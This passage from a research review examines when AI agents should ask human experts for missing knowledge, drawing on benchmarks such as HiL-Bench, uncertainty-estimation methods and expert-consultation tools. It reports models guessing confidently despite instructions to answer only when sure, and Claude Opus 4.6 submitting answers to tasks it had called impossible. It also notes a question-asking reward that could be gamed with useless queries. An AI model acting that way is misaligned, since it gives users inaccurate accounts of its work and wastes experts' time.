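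The argument for storage is largely right for the rounding arrangement. Once a clerk has explained the rule, the agent should save it, because asking again for every claim would waste the clerk's time. The agent still needs to consult people during tasks to learn things nobody thought to record, and to find out when a stored note no longer applies.

### New cases and outdated notes

A note covers the cases its author had in mind. Suppose the insurer merges with another company that rounds only the total. The note doesn't specify which rule then applies, so the safest course is to ask a clerk, who may know or can telephone the insurer. Kovalerchuk and Fegley's method has the same limit. They describe experts who realise that a case leaves out something important and add a question to cover it. In the grant example, one more yes-or-no question would double the possible cases from 128 to 256,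 and the expert would have to settle some of the new ones.

Arrangements also change without anyone updating the notes. If each insurer has a 2% chance of changing its rules in any month, more than a fifth of the notes will be wrong after a year. Sundaresan describes how companies built directories of who knows what, but people became too busy to update them, the entries went out of date and the directories fell out of use.

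PRAXIS partly solves this problem. After a successful task, it raises the confidence scores of the notes that contributed. After a failed task, it multiplies the scores of the notes the agent saw by 0.8. A note that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.72 after one failure and to 0.58 after two, at which point PRAXIS stops showing it to the agent. This can remove an outdated rounding rule from use, but it does not supply the new one. It also requires evidence that the task failed, which a hospital may get only when an insurer disputes a bill.

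*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found that when agents rewrite their own notes, or skills, without outside feedback, they tend to delete knowledge they would not have had on their own and rarely put it back. That is the knowledge most worth storing. An agent might shorten "this insurer rounds each line before adding" to "round to the nearest dollar", which reads well but loses the exception. Leaving the text alone and marking the unfamiliar parts raised success rates for all six agents tested, by an average of 4.8 points.

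Sundaresan proposes a form of storage that needs less upkeep. In Hivemind, each employee's AI assistant stores the reasoning from their work together, and other employees' assistants can query it with permission. If Alice has trouble with a login system, her assistant can retrieve Bob's solution to the same problem from three months earlier without interrupting him. Sundaresan has built a prototype but not measured its benefits. Hivemind could return the rounding arrangement only if a clerk had once mentioned it to an assistant, and it might return an old answer after the arrangement had changed.

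### Why people may not share what they know

Storing what people know also depends on their willingness to share it. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 employed people in the United States, and more than 80% reported knowing things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their employers had not documented. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, and a randomly chosen group saw a version that added that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff.

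People who had learned about the training were less willing to document work or record demonstrations of it. Among those with useful information in private messages or AI chats, the same group was about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. The effect is modest, and most of the answers concern what people say they would do. But they were also less willing to let their survey answers be used to train an AI system, which was a choice about their own data.

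Cullen and colleagues use an economic model to explain why withholding knowledge can be rational. An employer hires workers for two periods and trains an AI system on the knowledge they reveal in the first. In the second period, the system can do some of a worker's job if wage negotiations fail, so the worker has less bargaining power and earns less. Workers who foresee this reveal less in the first period, and under some conditions even the employer ends up worse off than without AI.

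In the survey, 70% of the workers asked about remedies wanted the right to sell their own data. According to the model, this could backfire, because each worker who sells makes the others easier to replace. Its results support having workers own the data collectively and bargain together.

Song and colleagues gave a similar choice to 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as an employee's confidential complaint about a manager, and software turned their answers into reusable notes. Of the 31 participants whose notes were for other professionals, 30 allowed their reuse, compared with 23 of the 30 whose notes were for AI systems. The difference is statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the study was so small.

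Participants in the AI group worried more about losing influence and control over how others would interpret their knowledge, and five of them feared being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They were also more likely to say that credit, or being able to correct and withdraw their notes later, would make them more willing to share. Most still agreed to share, though participants in a paid experiment may be more obliging than employees whose jobs are at stake.

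A clerk may also be reluctant to answer an agent's questions, since the agent can store the answers. But a clerk who answers one question at a time has more control than one who hands over a set of notes. The clerk can ask why the agent wants the information, leave out a confidential detail and judge whether the rule fits the case. This addresses the concern that both groups in Song and colleagues' study raised most often, that somebody would apply their knowledge out of context.

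A field trial running from July 2026 to July 2027 may provide better evidence on incentives. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes the trial, which takes place at a large consulting firm where employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. A randomly chosen half receive credit for doing so through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities.

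## Whether agents recognise when they should ask

A clerk willing to explain the rounding arrangement can help only if the agent asks. In early 2026, leading models mostly failed to ask when a task required it. The best models have since improved a great deal, but agents are still poor at noticing missing information when what they have looks complete.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the agent's chance of being right on its own and q the expert's chance of being right. Let L be the loss from an error and c the cost of asking, which includes the expert's time and any delay. An agent that goes ahead alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If it asks and follows the expert's answer, its expected loss is (1 − q)L + c. Asking is therefore better when

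(q − p)L > c, or equivalently p < q − c/L.

Suppose that using the wrong rounding rule costs the hospital $500, asking the billing desk costs $40, and the clerks are right 90% of the time. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 0.9 − 40/500 = 0.82. At 60%, the expected loss is $200 if it goes ahead and $90 if it asks. If the agent wrongly believes its chance is 95%, it won't ask, and the hospital will lose $110 more on average.

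An agent's mistaken belief about its own accuracy does harm only if the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold for asking. An agent that thinks it is 75% likely to be right when the true figure is 60% still asks, and loses nothing. Underconfidence can be costly too. An agent that thinks it is 60% likely to be right when the true figure is 95% spends $40 on a needless question and adds another $25 to its expected loss by following clerks who are right less often than it is.

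L covers only the losses that depend on the answer. If every claim to an insurer has a single line, rounding each line gives the same result as rounding the total, so the agent has no reason to ask which to do, however unsure it is. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, found that agents had no robust way to ask only when the information was worth more than the interruption.

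### Signals that could prompt a question

An agent cannot observe p, so it needs another signal. The simplest is repeated failure, which the Minecraft agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* tracks with a counter. This works when failures are visible and do little harm. In the planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user could reject a plan and let the agent revise it up to twice. The model GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked any questions, but its average loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an unusable one. A billing agent may get no such warning, because code with the wrong rounding rule runs without errors and the hospital might not hear from the insurer for weeks.

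Another option is to have the model state how confident it is. This takes few resources and works with any model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues found models' assessments of their own answers to be informative but imperfectly calibrated. Claude Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience are a reason not to rely on these assessments, because the model often guessed wrongly despite an instruction to answer only if it was confident.

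An agent can also answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Five differently worded versions of "round the total" would count as full agreement, while three answers for rounding the total and two for rounding each line would count as disagreement. Shaikh describes this as a strong signal of hallucination, but it misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as always assuming that insurers round the total. It also raises false alarms. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with this signal, an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro would have consulted an expert needlessly on about one question in ten.

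Disagreement is especially hard to interpret in programming, where two programs can look different and behave identically. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents. Before asking a question, the method looks for choices with real consequences, partly by running code, and considers what the user has already said. It chose questions more accurately than four coding agents did without it.

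Finally, software can read signals from inside the network. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software can measure how evenly those probabilities are spread across the alternatives. A "probe", a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, or reveal them only once the answer is complete, so these signals are mainly available to people who run their own models.

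### Updating the estimate during the work

Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, turns such signals into a running estimate of p. A small "junior" model starts a task and hands it to a stronger "senior" model if success begins to look unlikely. The junior model defers to another model rather than consulting a person, but once it has finished its answer, it follows the rule above and hands over if p is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of handing over.

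The estimate starts from π, the junior model's usual success rate. Each token then provides a piece of evidence e, such as how uncertain the model was when it wrote that token. If f₁(e) is how common that evidence is in runs that succeed and f₀(e) how common it is in runs that fail, the estimate B after t tokens is given by

log(B/(1 − B)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + the sum of log(f₁(e)/f₀(e)) over the t tokens.

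A model that usually succeeds 60% of the time starts with odds of success of 1.5 to 1. If it then generates a token with a level of uncertainty twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and its estimated chance of success drops to 43%. A second such token lowers it to 27%. Both frequencies come from past runs with known results, so the method does not assume that hesitation means failure or that fluency means success.

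Shaikh's simulations test whether the method behaves as the theory predicts. Their signals come from chosen formulas, so the results are not evidence about real language models, but they do show the value of waiting. A rule that only compared handing over now with finishing alone handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first token, and reached 93.4% accuracy. A rule that also accounted for evidence still to come handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy.

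Confident errors did the most damage. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, though the junior model's need for help had not fallen. Shaikh also proves that if the agent uses the simple rule, its extra expected cost is at most L times the average gap between its estimate and the best estimate that the signals allow. In the hospital example, the limit is $500 × 0.35 = $175, and the actual loss was $110.

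The test on real models was much narrower. Shaikh used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming tasks. The version with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3%, and the one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. By the end of an answer, the estimate based on token probabilities scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For part of each answer, the signal from individual tokens was useless or briefly reversed, with failing answers looking more certain than successful ones.

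Even this imperfect signal was useful. When the small model handed over tasks once the estimate fell below 50%, it passed on 37% of them, on average less than a third of the way through, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. Waiting until the small model had finished every answer gave the same accuracy but took about 41% more tokens than the small model alone. However, the larger model could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so no handover rule could have improved the results on the other 43.

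These are small, old models, and Shaikh tested only one pair, once, with a fixed threshold instead of the rule that allows for waiting. Token probabilities are probably also a weaker guide to unwritten facts than to hard programming problems. A model can assign high probability to code that rounds the total, because most code does that.

### HiL-Bench

The most direct test of whether agents ask for help is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. Annotators took 300 tasks that leading models could usually complete and removed or obscured information that the models needed. Half are software tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from the benchmark BIRD and require a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

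The tasks contain 1,131 of these gaps, or "blockers", an average of 3.8 each:

- **Missing information (42%).** A task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races but doesn't say how short a quick stop is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A task asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A task asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

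Trinh and colleagues excluded gaps that an agent could fill with a standard default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers.

Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a particular blocker, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool recognises about 91% of valid questions, so agents occasionally ask a valid question and get no help.

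Most blockers become apparent only during the work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database and 11% when it could see only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

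Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with six questions would have a precision of 67% and an Ask-F1 of about 73%.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
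|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SQL tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
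| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

*Results from Trinh and colleagues. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.*

Every model did far worse when it had to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on SQL tasks, and GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3% on software tasks. The pass rates make the models' judgment look worse than the recall figures do, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it succeeds at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on SQL.

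### How different models failed

The GPT models rarely asked, averaging between one and two questions per task, although more than half of their questions were useful. Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failures by type, and on SQL tasks it attributed 76–89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures to false beliefs. In one case, the documentation listed a column called "economic_resilience" as missing from the working database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". The ask_human tool barely changed this pattern, since models don't ask about gaps they haven't noticed.

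Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing that something was wrong but often didn't act on it. It was the only model to say outright that a task was impossible, and it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. Among failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, 9 of 20 were of this kind without the tool and 8 of 20 with it. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that recognising a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

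Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the tool on SQL tasks. Without it, Gemini often explored the database but never ran the decisive query. Its failures in using its tools fell from 50 to 17 when it had the tool, and most of the remaining failures came from running queries with the wrong details. It also asked the most questions on SQL, 6.6 per task, but only about a third were relevant.

Each of the four models resolved fewer than 40% of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so many common programming practices that they always have a plausible default. In SQL tasks, an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap. As with the obscure subjects in HalluHard, a little relevant knowledge seems to make models more likely to guess.

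### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. They trained it separately for SQL and software, using 120 tasks for each, and tested it on 30 others.

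Precision, recall and pass rates all improved. A model trained only on SQL tasks also got better at asking on software tasks, and vice versa, so the models had probably learned something general about recognising gaps. With 30 test tasks, though, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

The reward also penalises irrelevant questions very lightly. On a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns the agent 0.3 points, plus 0.25 at the end. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a blocker, so an agent could ask a clerk five useless questions for every useful one and still gain. A hospital would need a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

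Other researchers have trained agents to avoid both asking needlessly and failing to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask about 84% of the time across vague and complete instructions. Earlier models sometimes sought outside help unnecessarily. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B used a tool on more than half of a set of maths questions even though it could answer them without one. They then trained models on worked examples that explained when to search, run code or ask the user, which reduced tool use by 24% and improved performance.

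### How newer models do on HiL-Bench

Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The scores are probably the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, as in the original paper.

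Some of the rise may have other causes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper for both kinds of task combined, so Scale AI may have changed how it runs the test. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained on them. Still, agents can almost never pass these tasks without asking, so a rise from 10% to 65% between two OpenAI models is strong evidence that agents have become better at asking.

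Agents are still better at solving problems than at asking for missing information. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* in October 2026, while its score on HiL-Bench is 57%. The two tests use different tasks and software, so the difference in scores is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

Declining a question that a model can't answer also seems to be a different skill from noticing a gap during work. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on AA-Omniscience because it declined so often, but it completes only 50% of the tasks on HiL-Bench, which require it to ask. Fable 5.1 guessed far more on AA-Omniscience, yet its successor, Fable 5.2, is near the top of HiL-Bench. Programming ability also affects HiL-Bench scores.

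HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for help when they are blocked, mostly by missing or unclear instructions that the person who set the task could usually clarify. The simulated human always has the right answer. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot work out. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would recognise when it needs specialist knowledge, choose the right expert or cope with a wrong answer.

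### When the records look complete

Tang and colleagues set a harder problem, in which an agent's records may look complete but be wrong or out of date. The agent uses written records to plan operations such as delivery routes or staff rotas, while a simulated employee knows several facts that the records lack. Some are recent events, such as a lorry that broke down this morning. Others are standing rules that nobody wrote down, such as "our vans hold 60 crates at most". These unwritten rules resemble the insurer's rounding arrangement much more than most of HiL-Bench's blockers do.

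The 43 tasks also test whether agents ask about facts that matter. For each hidden fact h, software calculates

Δ(h) = the minimum over all plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}.

Δ is the loss that the safest plan could still incur if the agent doesn't find out about h. If the same plan is best whatever h turns out to be, Δ is zero and asking about h has no value. In one task, a factory blends sweets from several syrups. The current price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The current price of maltose changes the best recipe, and its Δ is 0.093.

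An agent can't always judge its questions one at a time, because the value of a question can depend on what else the agent knows. In a passenger transport task, a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes makes no difference if the agent knows only the written records, but it has a Δ of 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

Many of the important facts have a "twin" that sounds similar but doesn't affect the best plan. For example, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, while vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. An agent that reasons about its plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline more often than vehicle 2's.

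| Model | Questions per task | Unusable first plans | Loss of first plan | Loss after revisions | Loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

*Results from Tang and colleagues. Losses run from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an unusable one.*

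GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were unusable. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so they had only a weak preference for useful questions. On most of the larger tasks, that preference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered despite asking roughly 11 questions per task.

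The setting strongly affects how often GLM-5.3 Flash asks. It scores 56% on HiL-Bench, which it could not do without asking, yet it asked roughly one question for every two planning tasks. Both tests invite questions, and the planning agents also know that their first plan will count. One likely reason for the difference is that a HiL-Bench task usually contains something visibly wrong, such as an undefined term. In the planning tasks, the records give 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, and nothing suggests that it has changed. The coding agent tested with PRAXIS likewise showed no sign of noticing that it lacked the project's unwritten rules.

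The agents might do better in an office than in this test, because the simulated staff member answers only questions about particular objects, such as a vehicle or a driver. A broad question like "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful answer, since a full answer would reveal everything at once. A real dispatcher might well respond with the fact that matters most.

Simulated people can be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the staff member in 79 sessions. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A standard simulated user did this in only 7% of replies, so the researchers built a more realistic one for their main tests. An agent that works with real people may have to notice that it still lacks the answer and ask again.

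Telling an agent to ask first avoids some of these difficulties. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork into programming tasks and told agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 63%. Because the agents were told to ask, these results reflect how well they ask and use the answers, not whether they recognise the need. Records of the original jobs support asking early. On average, about 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. A billing agent could start by asking which insurers have special arrangements, but it would still have to notice gaps that emerge later.

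### How often deployed agents ask

Data from everyday use are more encouraging, although they cannot show whether agents ask at the right moments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong times. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it acts, may also affect the figures.

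The reasons for stopping have little to do with expert knowledge:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

*Common reasons, as classified by Claude from a large sample of sessions.*

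About 70% of the stops were requests for preferences, clearer instructions, access or permission. Only the person who set the task, or somebody with similar authority, could have answered most of these. Requests for diagnostic information come closest to consulting an expert, but they often need someone to run a test rather than provide special expertise.

Users' interruptions are better evidence of missing knowledge. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). New users interrupted in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) and experienced users in about 9%, so people supplied missing knowledge or corrections in roughly 2–3% of turns. In at least some of these cases, Claude presumably should have asked.

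The true number of missed questions is probably higher, because users can interrupt only when they notice a problem. Programmers can often test an agent's work as it goes, and many know the project well, but a hospital manager watching a billing agent may never have heard of the rounding arrangement. If the agent doesn't ask about it, the manager has no reason to step in, and the error would not show up in data like these. The sessions also date from late 2025 and early 2026, before the large improvements on HiL-Bench, so current agents may ask more often or about different things.

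## How consultation is built into agents and what experiments have found

Developers usually present a person to the model as one more tool, alongside web search or a database, and the agent's software sends the question to the person and returns the answer. Experiments provide good evidence that advice from people can get agents unstuck, but weaker evidence that the advice had to come from a person.

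### The expert as a tool

When a model uses a tool, it names the tool and fills in the inputs. The software then runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it continues. The tool need not be a program. ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI systems, includes one that reaches a human expert, which Zitnik Lab's *Human Expert Feedback System* (2026) documents. The lab is part of Harvard Medical School. A consultation works like this:

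1. The agent calls the tool with a question, a specialty and a priority. In the documentation's example, it asks a cardiologist, with high priority, what dose of aspirin to recommend for elderly patients.
2. The question appears on the expert's web page, which refreshes every 15 seconds.
3. The agent waits, or gets on with other work and checks for a reply later with a second call.
4. The expert types an answer, which the agent receives as text.
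5. The agent revises its plan to take account of the answer.

The tool handles every step except the last, which depends on the model. Published guidelines cover aspirin doses, so the question in the aspirin example wasn't worth asking an expert, even though the connection worked.

In August 2026, the developers successfully sent a made-up question and answer through the whole system. They had not finished the procedures for consent, data storage or checking who may use the tool, and they advised operators to keep it private. Operators must also arrange for experts to staff it, because the software provides only a way to reach them.

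A proposed standard, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), deals with experts who have to answer the same question repeatedly. Its example is a company of 500 people whose chatbot answers about 70% of staff questions and passes the rest to specialists. An employee asks whether parental leave is the same for adoption, and the personnel department replies by email. Three weeks later, another employee asks the same thing. Under the protocol, the chatbot would send the department the question with three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "case by case") and a default. The specialist would need about 30 seconds to reply, and the chatbot would save the answer for next time.

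Ready-made options save time and give the agent an answer it can easily use, but they work only if the agent has thought of the right one. If it asked the clerk whether to round totals up or to the nearest dollar, it would not learn from either answer that this insurer rounds each line.

### Experts for hire

An agent can also consult someone outside its organisation. Humwork, a start-up, connects agents to engineers, lawyers, designers and other specialists. According to Y Combinator's *Humwork*, a company profile on its investor's website, the expert talks directly to the agent rather than the user, and the answer goes into the agent's context. Humwork says it makes the connection in under 30 seconds. According to company figures reported in TestingCatalog's *Humwork A2P marketplace connects AI agents with experts*, experts in the test phase resolved 87% of questions and first responded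 in less than two minutes on average. The resolution rate is hard to interpret without knowing who decided that a question was resolved, because an agent that cannot judge an answer may accept a bad one.

Toloka, a data company, offers a similar service called Tendem. Its *Human expertise on tap for your AI agent* advertises more than 10,000 vetted experts and says that agents can keep working while they wait. According to Glama, a directory of tools for agents, the agent creates a task and waits for a price. Once the price is approved, a person does the work, which may take hours, and the agent collects the result. This is closer to delegating part of a job than to consulting an expert.

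In *Tendem* (2025), Toloka compared the Tendem service with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Upwork freelancers on 94 office tasks, such as market research and data collection. Reviewers who did not know the source of each result rated 74.5% of Tendem's results as good, compared with 53.2% of the freelancers' and 40.4% of ChatGPT Agent's. The median task took Tendem about 16 hours, compared with 35 hours for freelancers and six minutes for ChatGPT Agent. Tendem's median price was lower than the freelancers' ($32 against $50), but its average price was higher ($69 against $48) because a few tasks needed a lot of human work.

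The evaluation does not show how much the experts contributed, because Toloka did not run Tendem's own AI agent on the same tasks without them. Only one reviewer rated each result, and the tasks excluded regulated fields such as medicine and law, where specialist advice might matter most. No independent test of Humwork or Tendem appears to have been published.

Marketplaces like these supply knowledge that people carry from one employer to another. A hired programmer may have used the hospital's old library for years, but no outsider would know about the telephone agreement with the insurer.

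### An agent that asks for help in Minecraft

The Minecraft experiment by Wang and colleagues tests consultation with real people more directly. To make a stone pickaxe in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine stone. Without help, the agent sometimes tried to mine stone with its bare hands, or made the wooden pickaxe but then searched the surface for stone instead of digging down.

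The agent uses a language model, Qwen-plus, to divide each task into steps. A separate controller moves the character, using only what is visible on the screen. Wang and colleagues' system, AHCE, adds three parts to this agent:

- **A trigger.** A step counts as failed if it takes longer than a fixed limit. The agent first tries to correct itself, and asks for help after more than three failures in a row.
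- **A questioner.** A second language model reasons about the problem and writes a query to the expert. It reads the typed reply, asks follow-up questions if necessary, and writes a new plan.
- **A link back to the agent.** Software adds the new plan to Qwen-plus's instructions. It can also turn some advice directly into movement. For example, advice to leave a desert makes the character walk forward for ten seconds.

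Wang and colleagues trained the questioner by reinforcement learning on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several facts in sequence. To say where a film's director was born, for instance, a model must first find out who directed the film. They used no Minecraft material, so that the questioner would learn how to use an outside source instead of learning the rules of the game.

In training, the questioner attempts each question several times. If an attempt earns a reward r, its score is

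A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose one of four attempts earns one point and the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores about 1.73 and each of the others scores about −0.58. Training makes attempts like the successful one more likely and those like the others less likely. The questioner can therefore learn to write useful queries without anyone grading each one.

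Ten people with Minecraft experience acted as experts, and each took part in one trial of all 15 tasks. Easy tasks had one to three steps, medium tasks four or five, and hard tasks six to nine. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the questioner, in which the expert read the agent's raw log of actions and gave advice.

| Version | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time, medium tasks | Expert's time, hard tasks |
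|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 64% | 10% | none | none |
| Expert reads the raw log | 86% | 68% | 81 s | 310 s |
| Questioner with 7 billion parameters | 94% | 78% | 57 s | 122 s |
| Questioner with 32 billion parameters | 96% | 82% | 33 s | 79 s |

*Average results from Wang and colleagues. Every version completed all the easy tasks without help.*

### Having an expert and asking well

The raw-log version lets us separate the benefit of having an expert from the benefit of a larger questioner, and most of the improvement came from having an expert. On hard tasks, access to an expert raised the success rate by 58 percentage points, from 10% to 68%, and the larger questioner added 14 points. On medium tasks, the gains were 22 and 10 points.

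The extra 14 points are also uncertain, because a difference of that size could be due to chance. With ten participants and about five tasks at each level, each success rate reflects roughly 50 attempts, so the questioner added about seven successes on hard tasks. The rise from 10% to 68% is far too large to be due to chance.

The questioner's clearer benefit was saving the expert's time, which fell on hard tasks from an average of 310 seconds to 79. An expert who gets a specific question does not have to read a long log to find out what went wrong. If a clerk's time costs $60 an hour, the cost of a consultation would fall from about $5.17 to $1.32, which makes more questions worth asking.

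Wang and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could fail before asking for help, using one medium task (making a wooden sword) and one hard task (making a stone pickaxe). The agent always completed the sword unless the limit was above five failures. Its success rate on the pickaxe fell sharply when the limit was above three. The researchers suggest that an agent left alone for too long on a long task can get into a state it cannot recover from.

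Asking too early also wasted the expert's time. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from one failure to three on the pickaxe task, the share of total time that required a person fell from nearly 30% to about 10%. At higher limits, the expert's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds. The researchers chose three failures as the limit for the main experiment partly because of these results, so the setting suits the tasks they tested. A billing agent would need a different limit, or a different trigger, if its first failure could send thousands of wrong claims to an insurer.

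### What the Minecraft results leave open

Wang and colleagues did not compare the expert with a wiki or web search. They argue that a wiki could supply the rule about pickaxes but not the observation that the agent was wandering on the surface and needed to dig. That is true of a wiki alone, but a language model could read it together with the agent's log and give the same advice, a possibility the experiment did not test.

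Players have published a huge amount about Minecraft, and beginners' guides explain both that stone requires a pickaxe and that it lies underground. These facts are written down and common, although Wang and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as tacit and long-tail. Qwen-plus may have learned them but failed to use them when planning. A current model might need much less help, so the 72-point gain is a poor guide to how much an expert would add today.

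The agent without an expert was also at a disadvantage. The Minecraft agent it was based on could remember successful plans from earlier runs, but Wang and colleagues removed this memory to test planning from scratch. That was reasonable, but it removed stored knowledge, one of the main alternatives to asking a person. The agent without an expert also had no equivalent of the move for leaving a desert, so a small part of the gain may have come from this extra ability rather than the expert's advice.

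The study remains good evidence that a person can get a stuck agent moving again, and that the agent can turn free-form advice into action. It provides much less evidence about unwritten facts like the insurer's rounding rule, because getting that rule wrong would not trigger a consultation.

### A better-informed adviser or a smarter one

A test of Microsoft's agent system Magentic-UI comes closer to isolating the value of knowledge. *Magentic-UI* (2025) used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and other tools. Language models played the human user, just as a language model answers the questions in the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the simulated user was one of two kinds:

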